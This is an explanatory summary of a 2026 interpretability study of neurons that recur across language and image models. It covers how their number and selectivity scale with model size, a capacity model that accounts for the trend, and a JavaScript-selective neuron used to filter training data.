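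Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons that recur in different models, which they call Rosetta neurons. They used models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. To match neurons, they ran about 10 million tokens through two models of similar size and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other.

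The number of matches grew as a power law, in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$ for models with $N$ neurons, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match falls by half or more. Untrained models had few matches and no clear trend, so the result doesn't come from the matching procedure alone. The falling share also fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small.

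Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by the kurtosis of the scores that a neuron's output weights give to the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. Its average rose with model size for the shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In image models, where GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top images had one thing in common, the shared neurons became more selective with size and the others became less selective. The evidence for this decline therefore comes only from image models. Kurtosis also misses neurons whose effects pass through later layers, so the low kurtosis of unshared neurons in language models doesn't prove that they are polysemantic.

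The researchers explain both trends with a model of limited capacity. Suppose features have importance $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is a feature's rank and $\beta$ is greater than 1, and the network has a fixed budget per neuron for keeping features separate. The best way to spend the budget gives feature $r$ a separation of

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, a network four times as large has a cutoff twice as high. If the cutoff rises from 100 to 200, feature 50 goes from a separation of 3 to 15, and feature 150 gets some separation for the first time. So common features become cleaner and more features become separate, but the number of clean features grows more slowly than the network. This reproduces the observed pattern, though it assumes that there are always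 more features than neurons.

The shared neurons were also more specialized in larger Pythia models, with more of their strongest activations on code and mathematics and fewer on general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the change probably comes from size.

One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds so precisely to JavaScript that the researchers could use its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98. An unshared neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection, because it responds to web code more generally. Further training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the functions the shared neuron had picked lowered its perplexity on JavaScript from 6.73 to 3.02, almost the same as training it on correctly labelled JavaScript (3.01).
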